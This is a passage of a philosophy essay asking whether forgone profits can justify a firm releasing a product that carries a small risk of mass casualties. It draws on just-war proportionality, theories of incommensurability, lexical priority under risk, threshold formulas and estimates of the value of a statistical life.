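Kamm counts goods outside the just cause only if they are *conditions* of acting and not *aims*. An aim is what an agent acts to achieve, while a condition is an effect the agent does not aim at but would not act without. Suppose winning a battle would justify 100 civilian deaths, but the army cannot win without killing 110. The attack will also save 200 other civilians. Kamm thinks the army may attack in order to win, on condition that the 200 will live. If it could win by killing only 100, however, she would not let it kill ten more to save the 200. McMahan doubts that a benefit should count for less because someone intends it,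 and he thinks that saving 200 people might by itself justify killing ten. On Kamm's view, the investors' profit would be hard to count, because making it is the whole purpose of releasing early.

### Eberle's list and the permissive view

*Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory* (2023) discusses Christopher Eberle's proposal to count only goods to which people have a right and only evils that wrong someone. Unlike Hurka, Eberle applies the same test to goods and evils. On his view, new technology, art and entertainment do not count in a war's favour, and a fall in green investment caused by a just war does not count against it.

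Eberle's test would count the deaths in the delay case, because people have a right not to be killed, but not the forgone profit, because investors have no right to a profit that nobody promised them. Wages that a dismissed worker had already earned and a pension that an employer had promised would also count if the delay prevented payment. Most of the $200 billion would not count.

The article objects that effects can matter even when nobody has a right to them. Eberle gives no weight to the suffering of a guilty attacker's family. But if two ways of killing the attacker would be equally painful for her, and one would also disfigure her body and add to her family's anguish, it seems clear that one should choose the method that doesn't. The article concludes that if the family's anguish matters when choosing between methods, it should also matter to whether killing is proportionate at all.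 A defender of Eberle can resist that step, because a consideration can decide between two permissible acts without being able to make a wrong act permissible. For example, a fugitive from tyranny might choose which getaway car to steal by its colour, even though the colour has no bearing on whether he may steal it.

The article defends a *permissive view*, on which every good and bad effect counts but some weigh more than others. It makes three objections to Hurka. The first is that his contributing causes look arbitrary, since he admits that he can find no feature they share and calls them items on a list. The article suggests that the category exists mainly to include goods that plainly matter to proportionality but cannot justify starting a war on their own.

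A more troubling objection is that Hurka counts economic harm but not economic benefit. A war against rebels who raid border towns may be very expensive, yet it may also let the economy grow by stopping the raids. Nobody can tell whether the war does economic harm overall without counting both effects. According to the article, Hurka argued in 2014 that economic benefits are relevant when they reduce a war's net economic harm but not when they produce a net economic gain. The article questions this cutoff because economic benefits are rarely merely economic. They affect how well people live and what opportunities they have.

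"Merely economic" is a poor description of some of the benefits in Hurka's own example, since ending a depression can mean that children eat. But it may be right to count the hunger averted without counting every dollar of growth. A comfortable saver who loses $2,000 is not in the position of a hungry child, and anyone who doubts that pure benefits can justify harm has a principled reason to treat the two differently.

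The article's remaining objection is that it is unclear why harmful operations should face a different standard from harmless ones. A government might track a hacker's network simply to learn how to improve its own defences, and the economic benefits of better defences surely count in favour of doing so. McMahan and McKim similarly wrote in 1993 that if a means is benign enough, virtually any good effect counts in its favour. A threshold deontologist can reply that any benefit can count in favour of an operation that harms nobody because there is no constraint to override, whereas killing people has to be justified, and it is not arbitrary to demand a special kind of reason for that.

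The permissive view already accounts for such deaths by giving them extra weight. Harm an agent does directly weighs more than harm in which its agency is not directly involved, and it matters whether the victims consented or are liable. The weights also reflect fairness. A gain for poor people can count for more than the same gain for rich people, and some benefits can count negatively because the recipients have no reasonable claim to them. The article leaves open whether many small benefits can add up to outweigh a serious harm.

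It gives no numbers, but the verdict in the delay case depends heavily on them. Suppose deaths count ten times over because the firm would cause them, and the investors' gains count at half their value because most investors are comfortably off. The 1,000 expected deaths then count as $140 billion and the $200 billion in gains counts as $100 billion, so the firm has to wait. If waiting would cost $300 billion, the gains count as $150 billion and the firm may release. A fairly modest change in the estimate of the firm's losses therefore decides whether it may endanger the public.

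Critics may worry that the permissive view would allow far too many attacks and be easy for governments to abuse. The article replies that the right principle in ideal conditions may not be the right rule in practice, where attackers misidentify targets and leaders twist moral principles to suit themselves. For practical use, it favours a stricter standard of just cause. It also considers a practical list of relevant goods, which might keep leaders from being tempted by the economic rewards of an attack, but doubts that such a list will be necessary.

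The case for such a list looks stronger when a firm makes the decision. Its managers answer to the people who would gain, and they estimate both the danger and the profit. If they put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 when it is 1 in 10,000, they will think they are causing 100 expected deaths instead of 1,000. Someone who believes profits count in principle could therefore support a rule that forbids firms from citing them.

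### Benefits at other people's expense

Kamm's distinction depends on what the agent intends. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, thinks that the doctrine of double effect should not be explained by intentions. The doctrine holds that it is harder to justify harming someone as a means than as a side effect. Philosophers usually say this is because intending harm is worse than foreseeing it. Nye objects that this explanation makes the purity of an agent's heart more important than other people's lives. He proposes that if an act benefits some people at the expense of others, the benefits count for less as reasons to do it.

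Nye compares this with a promise made under duress. A promise to go to the shop is normally a reason to go. If someone extracted the promise with threats, that reason is weaker, but the threats are not themselves a reason to stay at home. Similarly, Nye thinks a benefit that depends on harm to someone else is not bad in itself, but it does less to justify the harm. Suppose a rescuer can reach either five drowning swimmers or one. If she saves the five, they benefit *instead of* the one, and their lives count in full. But if she lets a man be pushed in front of a runaway trolley because his body will stop it before it hits five others, the five benefit *at his expense*, and their lives count for less in favour of letting it happen.

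This distinction bears on whether the $200 billion is a gain or a cost. If an asteroid threatened the public and a firm kept $200 billion that could have paid to deflect it, the firm's investors would benefit instead of the public. In the delay case, the act that produces the profit also creates the danger, however the $200 billion is described.

It is less certain that the investors would profit at the public's expense in Nye's sense. Their profit does not require anyone to die, and they would do better if nobody did, so it does not come at the public's expense if that means the benefit must depend on the harm itself. But Nye favours a broader reading, which also covers benefiting people by bringing about events that produce harm to others. He thinks driving over one person trapped on a road to reach five who are drowning would be about as abhorrent as pushing a man in front of the trolley,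 even though the trapped person's death would be a side effect. The release produces the profit and may produce the disaster, so on this broader reading the profit does come at the public's expense.

Even so, Nye's principle gives less weight to every benefit that comes at someone's expense, including saving the five people on the track, so it does not favour lives over money. A restrictive view needs a further argument that economic benefits in particular should count for little or nothing.

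Using the principle together with a threshold also risks counting the same consideration twice. Nye offers the weakening of benefits as an explanation for constraints. Counting such benefits at a tenth of their value has the same effect as requiring ten times as much benefit as harm, since either way the firm needs $140 billion to offset the expected deaths. Someone who did both for the same reason would demand $1.4 trillion. Discounting money because it is money would rest on a different reason, so that discount could reasonably be added to a threshold.

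### From armies to firms

Hurka's rule cannot apply to a firm unchanged, because it suits conflicts that begin with wrongdoing, and most commercial decisions don't begin that way. Nobody has attacked the firm, so it has no just cause, and if only the goods in a just cause count, the rule excludes lives as well as profit. Suppose releasing a product early would save a million people from a natural disease. Those lives would not count, because the disease is not a wrong that anyone has committed, but threshold deontologists want to count them.

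Hurka's judgement about the recession may hold even without the rule. If the only way to end a recession were to open a power station that would certainly kill 1,000 people living nearby, most people would probably refuse, and their refusal is just as convincing outside war. But this is an intuition about one kind of case, and it does not explain why a smaller economic benefit would count for nothing rather than too little. Someone who thinks a sufficiently terrible depression would justify opening the power station will want that explanation.

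In the power station example, people are certain to die, whereas the firm's release will very probably kill nobody. However, Hurka notes that when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause to defend the country, yet most people think it would have been horribly wrong to try, because that might have started a global nuclear war. A mere chance of catastrophe can therefore make even a war with a just cause disproportionate. The example does not settle whether a chance as small as 1 in 10,000 is enough, but the firm would be taking its risk to protect a year's profit rather than a nation's freedom.

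A government may also give extra weight to its own citizens, and a firm might claim the same licence to favour its investors. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka argues that less of this partiality is permissible when a nation is doing harm. It may save its own people from a natural disaster rather than a larger number of foreigners, but it may not kill that many foreigners to protect its own people from terrorists. Shareholders can buy and sell their shares within a day, so their tie to a firm is usually much looser than citizenship. If even citizenship gives a government only a limited licence to harm outsiders, shareholding gives a firm very little licence to endanger the public for its investors' benefit.

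Hurka's later chapter also limits the alternatives an agent may compare a harmful act with. A nation's war does not become proportionate because the nation would otherwise fight an even more destructive and unjust one, since it must compare the war with something it may permissibly do. The same limit should apply to a firm whose managers warn that, without this year's profit, they will dismiss their safety staff and release something worse next year. The firm can permissibly wait and keep the staff, so it cannot count avoiding its own future wrongdoing as a benefit of releasing now.

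Liability is harder to apply to the delay case. In war, people who pose a wrongful threat lose some of their protection, and an aggressor's gains do not offset the harm to its victims. In the delay case, the firm comes closest to being the aggressor, since its system is the source of the danger. That suggests the firm's owners should bear the cost of removing the danger before the public bears any of the risk. But McMahan ties liability to moral responsibility, which comes in degrees. A founder who presses for early release may have considerable responsibility, while a cleaner whose pension fund bought the shares without asking her has almost none.

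## Whether money and lives can be weighed on one scale

A familiar explanation for Hurka's judgement that merely economic goods cannot justify killing is that money and lives do not belong on the same scale. People mean at least four different things by this: that neither is better or worse than the other, that lives always come first, that a person has a dignity no price can express, or that certain things should never be for sale. Only the second claim implies that we should choose lives over money in every case, and it is hard to defend when the danger is small.

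### Four claims about money and lives

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A test for this is to improve one option slightly. Someone who cannot rank a career in law above or below one in music may still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds $1,000 to its offer. If the careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made law the better option.

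If the investors' loss and the expected deaths are incomparable, the loss is not worse than the deaths, so the firm has no lesser-evil justification. This does not show that the lives are worth more than the money. Suppose a government could save 1,000 people from an earthquake by spending $200 billion. Refusing would not infringe a constraint against endangering anyone, and incomparability gives the government no reason to think spending the money would be better. In the delay case, the constraint protects the public because it holds unless something outweighs it, and an incomparable loss does not.

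It is also hard to believe that money and lives are incomparable at every scale. Almost anyone would say that losing $200 billion is worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single death. If the two are comparable in that case, anyone who wants to exclude money completely has to explain why they stop being comparable as the danger grows, and why no larger loss could make them comparable again.

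Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, draw on Raz's related idea of *constitutive incommensurability*, that refusing to compare some things with money is part of being a friend or a parent. On this view, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars has already failed as a friend. That is plausible for friendship, but a safety regulator has to compare costs with risks to do the job. It is not clear that a firm's relationship with eight billion strangers is more like a friend's than a regulator's.

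*Lexical priority* is much stronger than incomparability. It ranks any number of lives above any amount of money, so the firm must wait, and the government must spend the $200 billion even if the earthquake threatens only one person. The government would also have to pay for every measure that might save a life before spending anything on parks or libraries.

The claim about dignity comes from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he wrote that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something above all price has no equivalent and so has a dignity. Neither money nor another living person can replace someone who has died, so if the lack of an equivalent meant that nothing could outweigh a life, it would be wrong to kill one person to save a million. Threshold deontologists reject that conclusion. They could say that when lives compete, people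 with dignity are at risk on both sides, and respect for each of them favours saving many more. The comfortable saver has dignity too, but losing $2,000 does not threaten it, so on this view her loss would not count toward the threshold.

Elizabeth Anderson developed Kant's contrast in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that we value things in different ways, and that people call for respect while commodities are for use. On her view, a firm that enters deaths in its accounts as one more cost has the wrong attitude to the people who may die, even if its calculation favors waiting. But this criticizes how the firm reasons, while a threshold concerns which facts could justify the release. A firm that reasoned badly might still have had a justification available.

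In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer listed *blocked exchanges*, things that money should not buy, such as votes, verdicts and exemption from military service. He worried that people who do well in the market would otherwise dominate areas of life where money should have no influence. Blocking a sale does not imply that the things exchanged cannot be compared in value. Buying a vote for $50 is wrong even if the candidate knows exactly what the vote is worth to the voter.

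In the delay case, the firm would impose the danger on people without asking, which seems worse than buying their agreement. Since nobody is selling anything, Walzer's idea applies only by extension, on the ground that owners of capital would decide how much danger everyone else faces. An elected government that authorised the release would largely avoid this complaint, even if its reason was the same $200 billion.

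### An argument for excluding money

The most promising argument for exclusion relies on incomparability, because it does not have to show that lives always win:

1. Release infringes a constraint, so the firm may release only if this averts something much worse than the deaths it risks.
2. One thing can be much worse than another only if the two are comparable.
3. No merely financial loss, however large, is comparable with those deaths.
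4. So no merely financial loss can justify the release.

A loss is merely financial if it leaves nobody hungry, ill or destitute. Those harms count separately. The first premise applies lesser-evil justification to the delay case, and the second is hard to deny.

The argument shows that money cannot justify the release by itself, but not that money cannot help justify it. Suppose the threshold is ten deaths averted for each one caused, and the release would save 9,900 patients while causing 1,000 expected deaths. The release would then fall 100 lives short of the threshold. McMahan's reasons for giving up the No Sense Argument suggest that the investors' money might make up the difference, and ruling this out would require a further premise. In the delay case, however, the release saves nobody, so money would have to justify it alone, and the argument rules that out if its third premise is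 true.

That premise seems to conflict with what people do every day. A country could prevent many road deaths by limiting every car to 20 miles per hour, but no country does, because journeys would take too long and goods would cost more. Every railway stops spending on safety at some point, even though another million dollars would prevent another accident. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, notes that he can justifiably run some risk of killing an innocent person by driving to the store for popcorn and chocolate. With enough trips like this, somebody is sure to die for something trivial. If all this is permissible, money and convenience must be comparable with deaths, and must sometimes outweigh the risk of death.

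A railway that declines to fit better brakes may be failing to protect its passengers without infringing a constraint against endangering them. Its budget shows at most that lives do not have lexical priority in decisions about how much to spend on saving them. Drivers are harder to explain this way, because they kill people rather than fail to protect them.

One reply is that most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it, because they drive, ride on buses or eat food that came by lorry. A higher speed limit slightly raises each person's chance of dying but shortens her journeys, and she could reasonably accept that for her own sake. In the delay case, all 8 billion people bear the risk, but only one in 80 of them gets any money.

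Consent is a weaker reply. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to the danger, but drivers do not ask pedestrians for consent, and small children cannot give it. Voters choose the governments that set speed limits, but people who voted for the losing side face the same risks from traffic.

Others say that ordinary risks are acceptable because the people who bear them benefit overall. The firm could arrange this by paying $1.75, the value of each person's added risk, to all 7.9 billion people who own no shares. That would cost about $14 billion and leave about $186 billion. On this view, releasing the system and paying everyone should be acceptable too. Someone who still objects probably thinks that consent matters after all, or that a small payment cannot make up for a small chance of so large a disaster. But the firm in the delay case does not intend to pay anyone,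 and its ability to pay them does not benefit them.

Anyone who gives these replies also gives up the premise they were meant to defend. Someone who would accept $1.75 for a 1 in 8 million chance of death has compared money with her own death. Those who give the replies accept that comparison and object only to weighing one person's money against another person's life. A defender of exclusion could therefore claim instead that no merely financial loss to some people is worse than the deaths of *others who gain nothing*. This premise is more plausible, but it depends on who gains and who loses, and like Nye's principle it does not by itself explain why money should be treated differently from lives.

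### Lexical priority and small risks

Philosophers usually discuss lexical priority using headaches. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* describes a vast number of people whose fairly minor headaches will last another hour unless an innocent person dies. Many people would spare the one person no matter how many others have headaches. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) explains why this judgement causes problems when the death is only possible.

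The standard theory of choice under risk multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get an act's *expected utility*:

EU(*A*) = Σ Pr(*O* | *A*) × *u*(*O*)

In expected utility theory, the best act is the one with the highest total after each outcome's value is multiplied by its probability. If every headache is equally bad, a death can be worse than any number of headaches only if it is infinitely bad. Any risk of death is then infinitely bad too, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Smith imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but carry a 1 in 5, 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the safest drug, but the theory permits any of them because all three have an expected utility of minus infinity.

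One fix is to give each outcome two scores, one for deaths and one for headaches, and use the headache score only to break ties. The drugs then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the safest ranks highest. But suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so the driver must stay at home, even if a billion people have headaches.

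The same thing happens with the $200 billion. In the delay case, release scores −1,000 for deaths and waiting scores zero, so the firm must wait. If the chance of disaster fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 trillion, release would cause only a millionth of an expected death, and the firm would still have to wait. A view that gives this answer would forbid nearly everything firms do, so its verdict in the delay case doesn't really depend on how great the danger is.

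Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a similar difficulty for absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting him will save them. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. An absolutist who thinks it always wrong to kill the innocent could say that shooting is permissible if the chance that he is innocent is low enough, say below 5 per cent. Now suppose there are two skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. By this rule, it is permissible to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84 per cent, so shooting both seems impermissible.

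Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, sets out the absolutist's options for dealing with risk. A ban on every act that risks violating a constraint would rule out almost every act. If the ban covered only acts that are certain to violate one, it would rule out almost nothing, because nobody is ever quite certain. Banning acts only when the probability of a violation exceeds some limit avoids both results, but it lets permissible risks add up to an impermissible one. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, a firm could release ten systems that each carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. An eleventh would take the combined chance over the limit, although it is no more dangerous than the others.

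Lee-Stronach proves that this problem affects every theory that judges a risky act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, provided the theory permits some risks, forbids others and gives a verdict in every case. He thinks absolutists can avoid the problem by comparing an act with its alternatives, for example by forbidding any act that does not minimize wrongdoing. Such a rule would forbid release in the delay case, because waiting endangers nobody. It would also seem to forbid the drive to the pharmacy, unless leaving a friend in pain also wrongs her.

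Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics using orthodox expected utility theory. An absolutist can do this by denying that every headache, or every lost dollar, adds the same amount of badness. Suppose each further dollar lost matters a little less, and the total badness never exceeds a tenth of the badness of one death. No financial loss could then outweigh a certain death, but a large enough one could outweigh a 1 in 20 chance of a death. For the investors' loss to outweigh the danger in the delay case, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1 in 100 million, or below 1 in a billion with a threshold of ten to one.

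This gives sensible results in both the delay case and the drive to the pharmacy. But it implies that the last investor's $2,000 loss counts for almost nothing because so many other people have already lost $2,000. Her loss is as bad for her as theirs are for them, and it is odd that it should matter less because others have lost money too.

Many absolutists prefer to ignore very small risks. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) cites eight works on this approach. If people may disregard any chance below 1 in 50 million, the drive to the pharmacy is permissible. Martin Smith objects that the result depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. To adapt his example, suppose that ten pills in a pile of 100 million are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any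 particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 100 million, so someone who considered them one at a time could ignore them all. If she also considered each painkiller separately, she would have to ignore every outcome and would have nothing to base a decision on.

A firm could use a safety report to split a risk into parts small enough to ignore. If its engineers listed 1,000 separate ways for the system to cause the disaster, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, a rule that ignored anything below 1 in a million would let the firm dismiss every item, even though the overall probability of disaster would be about 1 in 10,000.

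Smith's solution is to define a negligible risk by how *abnormal* the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. If a careful driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, something unusual has happened, such as brake failure or a sudden loss of consciousness. Picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile, or even one particular poisoned pill, would need no special explanation. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts therefore does not make it more abnormal. Smith still uses ordinary probabilities to compare the dangers that remain.

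On this account, whether the firm may ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster depends on how the disaster would come about. If the engineers know of a flaw that will cause a disaster whenever the system receives a certain rare input, a disaster would need no special explanation, and the firm may not ignore the risk. If a disaster could happen only after several independent safeguards had failed for unrelated reasons, it might be abnormal enough to disregard. That seems too lenient when 10 million lives are at stake. Smith accepts that the limit can vary with the stakes, so a defender could make it much stricter here, but would then need a way to decide how strict.

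### How people judge such trades

The second experiment by Tetlock and colleagues tested how people react when someone weighs a child's life against money. The 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In half the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. The researchers called this a *taboo trade-off*. In the other half, he had one liver and two dying boys, which they called a *tragic trade-off*. They also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Participants rated his decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

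| Robert's choice | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.41 |
| Saved Johnny instead of spending the money on the hospital | 2.45 |
| Saved the other boy | 3.81 |
| Saved Johnny instead of the other boy | 3.72 |

Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was choosing between Johnny and the money. When money was involved, their outrage averaged 4.48 after a difficult decision and 3.23 after an easy one. It was lowest, at 1.51, when he quickly chose to save Johnny. Participants who had read about the choice involving money were also more willing than the others to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, as if they wanted to reaffirm a value the story had threatened.

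These results fit Anderson's view that there is something wrong with even treating a life as a cost. But they show why outrage is a poor guide to whether an act is permissible. Robert does the same thing for Johnny whether he decides in a minute or after a week, so people who resent him for taking a week are partly judging his character. The money would also have paid for equipment and doctors, which might have saved other patients, so the experiment did not really set a life against profit. And Robert was deciding whether to rescue a child, whereas the firm would be endangering people who were safe.

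In their first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from political groups and asked them about trades much like Walzer's blocked exchanges, such as buying and selling votes, jury trials and exemption from the draft. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. Only 12 students counted as libertarians, so this is weak evidence about libertarians in general, but it suggests that people's sense of what should not be for sale depends partly on their politics.

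The reactions also depend on how someone describes the choice. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with trading a sacred value for money when someone presents the trade as routine or tragic. A firm could exploit this by calling its forgone profit "funding for future safety research". If only the wording changes people's minds, at least one of their reactions is mistaken, but they may have good reason to change their minds if they learn something true about where the money will go.

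*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, reports experiments that come closer to testing a threshold, though they compare lives only with other lives. In one, Harry can stop a terrorist attack only through a plan that kills bystanders. Participants rated their confidence that he should go ahead on a scale from −5 to 5. Most were confident that he should not kill 99 people to save 100, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. They were about evenly split over killing one to save two. This two-to-one threshold is far lower than the fifty to one that Nagel mentioned.

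The ratio of lives saved to lives lost mattered more to participants than the difference between them. Killing one to save two, ten to save 20 and 100 to save 200 all received nearly the same rating. When the experimenters varied the probability of killing, participants mostly responded to the expected number of deaths. They treated a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people much like killing one for certain. But they were less willing to accept uncertainty about the benefits. They tended to approve of killing four people to save five for certain, and to disapprove of killing four for a 1 per cent chance of saving 500.

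If people judged the delay case in the same way, some of these tendencies would favour the investors. Participants preferred benefits that were certain, as the investors' $200 billion is. When participants had to choose between certainly killing one bystander and running a 25 per cent risk of killing four, they preferred to spread the risk, and the release would put each member of the public in only tiny danger. They also strongly resisted raising anyone's chance of death to 100 per cent, which the release would not do. But participants who responded to expected deaths would treat the release much like killing 1,000 people. None of these findings shows how participants would react to a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million, or whether they would accept money as the benefit instead of lives saved.

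Nelkin and colleagues say that how people reason does not by itself settle which moral theory is correct. They treat judgements about cases as evidence to weigh against independently plausible general principles. On this approach, the experiments are some evidence against absolutism, since many people think that saving enough lives can justify a killing. The outrage at Robert is weaker evidence for excluding money, because a permissive theorist who gives a child's life much more weight than $1 million would also expect people to condemn Robert. To test for exclusion, researchers would have to ask whether any sum could make a difference.

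## How much money would equal a catastrophe

If money counts toward a threshold at a fixed rate, we can calculate how large a loss would cross it from assumptions about the dollar value of a life, the weight of a financial loss relative to a death, and the number of deaths a firm must avert for each one it causes.

### Thresholds as formulas

In *Law, Morality, And Economics* (2008), the legal scholars Zamir and Medina proposed building moral constraints into the economic analysis of law, an idea they developed in their book *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010). They object to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it judges acts and rules only by their outcomes. They think moderate deontology fits most people's intuitions and much legal doctrine, but it arguably lacks rigour and precision. So they keep the economist's method and add a *threshold function*, a formula for deciding whether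 an act that infringes a constraint does enough good to be permissible.

Such a formula could multiply the harm, so that with a multiplier of 10, killing one person requires saving more than 10 and killing 1,000 requires saving more than 10,000. Or it could demand a fixed surplus, such as 1,000 lives. Killing one person would then require saving more than 1,001, and killing a million would require saving more than 1,001,000. Because a fixed surplus adds almost nothing to the requirement when the numbers are large, a multiplier seems the better choice for catastrophes.

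Someone also has to decide which effects go into the formula. Zamir and Medina's chapter on free speech discusses whether to leave out harms that are small, improbable or far in the future. *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency* (Wonnell 2011), an article about their book, cites the book on the lexical priority of lives over money. Under a formula with this priority, no amount of money could justify a death. Writing the threshold as a formula therefore doesn't settle which goods are relevant, though it does make it possible to see what would be lost under each side's answer.

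### The sum for the delay case

The following function is much simpler than anything a court would need, and it is not Zamir and Medina's own. Release is permissible only if

*w* × *L* / *v* > *m* × *D*

Here *L* is the economic loss from waiting and *v* is the dollar value of a life, so *L* / *v* converts the loss into a number of lives. The weight *w* runs from 0, for someone who excludes money, to 1, for someone who counts it in full. *D* is the expected number of deaths from release, and the multiplier *m* is the number of deaths the firm must avert for each one it causes.

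The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives a *v* of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the investors' $200 billion is equivalent to about 14,100 lives. If 1,000 deaths are expected, that amount permits release if *m* is below about 14.1. If money counts at a tenth of its value, *m* has to be below about 1.4. If *w* is zero, the left side is always zero, and no loss permits release.

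Only the ratio *m* / *w* affects the verdict, because the weight and the multiplier are on opposite sides of the inequality. With a multiplier of 10, release is permissible if money counts in full but not if it counts at half, because the ratio is then 20.

How high should *m* be? Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, argues that a view with low thresholds hardly deserves to be called deontology. He would be uneasy about weighting constraints against consequences at 70 to 30 or 80 to 20, which correspond to multipliers of about 2.3 and 4. He takes Nagel's ratio of fifty to one much more seriously, but Nagel was discussing deliberate killing, and the firm doesn't intend to kill anyone. On the sliding version of threshold deontology, lesser wrongs take less to justify. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping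 on a baby. If risking people's lives is a lesser wrong than killing them on purpose, a multiplier of 10 might be appropriate for the firm, and full counting would then permit release. But it isn't obvious that risking the lives of 10 million people is that much less wrong than deliberate killing.

Now suppose the disaster would kill everyone, still with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, *D* rises from 1,000 to 800,000. The investors' loss is worth less than a fiftieth of that, so even a consequentialist who required only that the benefits equal the harms would tell the firm to wait. The table shows how large the loss would have to be before release became permissible.

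| Multiplier *m* | Delay case, money in full | Delay case, money at a tenth | Extinction, money in full | Extinction, money at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.2 billion | $142 billion | $11.4 trillion | $114 trillion |
| 10 | $142 billion | $1.42 trillion | $114 trillion | $1,136 trillion |
| 50 | $710 billion | $7.1 trillion | $568 trillion | $5,680 trillion |

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. With a multiplier of 10, a firm that counted money in full would have to prevent the loss of roughly a year's world output before it could run a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. No single product could plausibly be worth that much in a year. So for extinction, people who disagree about whether money counts can still agree about what the firm should do, unless they think the probability is far lower. At 1 in 100 million, *D* is only 80, and $200 billion would be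 enough even with Nagel's multiplier.

These figures count only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and counting those lives would make *D* much larger. It is unclear whether a constraint against endangering people protects people who would never exist. But anyone who leaves them out has less reason to give weight to forgone profits, which would also never exist.

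### Deaths from lost income

A defender of exclusion cannot ignore financial losses completely, because poverty kills people. If waiting makes some people poorer and they die sooner as a result, those deaths count toward the threshold on any view that counts lives. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued in *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures* (1990) that safety regulation can cause deaths in this way, because the people who pay for it have less to spend on their own health and safety.

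What economists call *health-health analysis* compares the deaths a rule prevents with the deaths its cost causes. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation, says these costs cause deaths by reducing personal income, which leads people to spend less on their health. Broughel and Viscusi's *Death by Regulation* (2017), published by Mercatus, estimated that a rule can be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents if it costs more than $99.3 million per life saved. Their later article, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), raised the estimate to $108.5 million for 2019, with a range from $83.1 million to $133.8 million.

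This is a problem for anyone who thinks the firm should obviously wait, because waiting costs $200 million for each expected death it prevents. If every $108.5 million of lost income leads to one death, the delay would cause about 1,840 deaths to prevent 1,000. Somebody who cared only about the number of deaths, and gave money itself no value, would release the system.

| Economic loss | Equivalent lives at a VSL of $14.2 million | Deaths from lost income at $108.5 million each (range) |
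|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 14,100 | 1,840 (1,490 to 2,410) |
| $1 trillion | 70,400 | 9,220 (7,470 to 12,000) |
| $10 trillion | 704,000 | 92,200 (74,700 to 120,000) |

A loss can have the value in the middle column even if nobody dies from it, while the right-hand column is an estimate of how many people the loss would kill. Adding the two would count part of the loss twice, because people value money partly because it pays for health care.

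A threshold deontologist can accept the death estimates in the right-hand column and still forbid release in the delay case, because averting 1,840 deaths does not justify causing 1,000 if the threshold is two to one or higher. The estimated deaths from a $1 trillion loss fall just short of a ten-to-one threshold, but those from a $10 trillion loss exceed even the 50,000 that Nagel's ratio requires. So if the estimate is right, someone who refuses to count money itself could still accept endangering people to prevent a large enough economic collapse.

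The estimate is probably too high for the delay case. It is in 2019 dollars, and the Department of Transportation's VSL has risen by about 30 per cent since then. If the cost per death rose at the same rate, losing the $200 billion would cause about 1,400 deaths. The estimate is also for expenditures in general, while most of the investors are comfortably off and can lose $2,000 without missing a visit to the doctor. A firm worried about these deaths would also have cheaper ways to save lives than endangering the public. At the $4,000 per life that Oberman cites for good anti-poverty programmes, less than $8 million would save as many people, though not the same ones.

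Economists have also disagreed widely about the figure. *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (1999), by Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Viscusi, puts it at about $15 million, after allowing for the effect of lower incomes on habits such as smoking and heavy drinking. At that figure, the investors' loss would cause more than 13,000 deaths, nearly as many as the VSL conversion gives. Even estimates that share an author differ sevenfold, which is a reason not to rely on any of them for a decision about 10 million lives.

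The evidence about job loss is more direct. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the first half of the 1980s after years with the same employer. Their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than otherwise expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose between a year and eighteen months of life.

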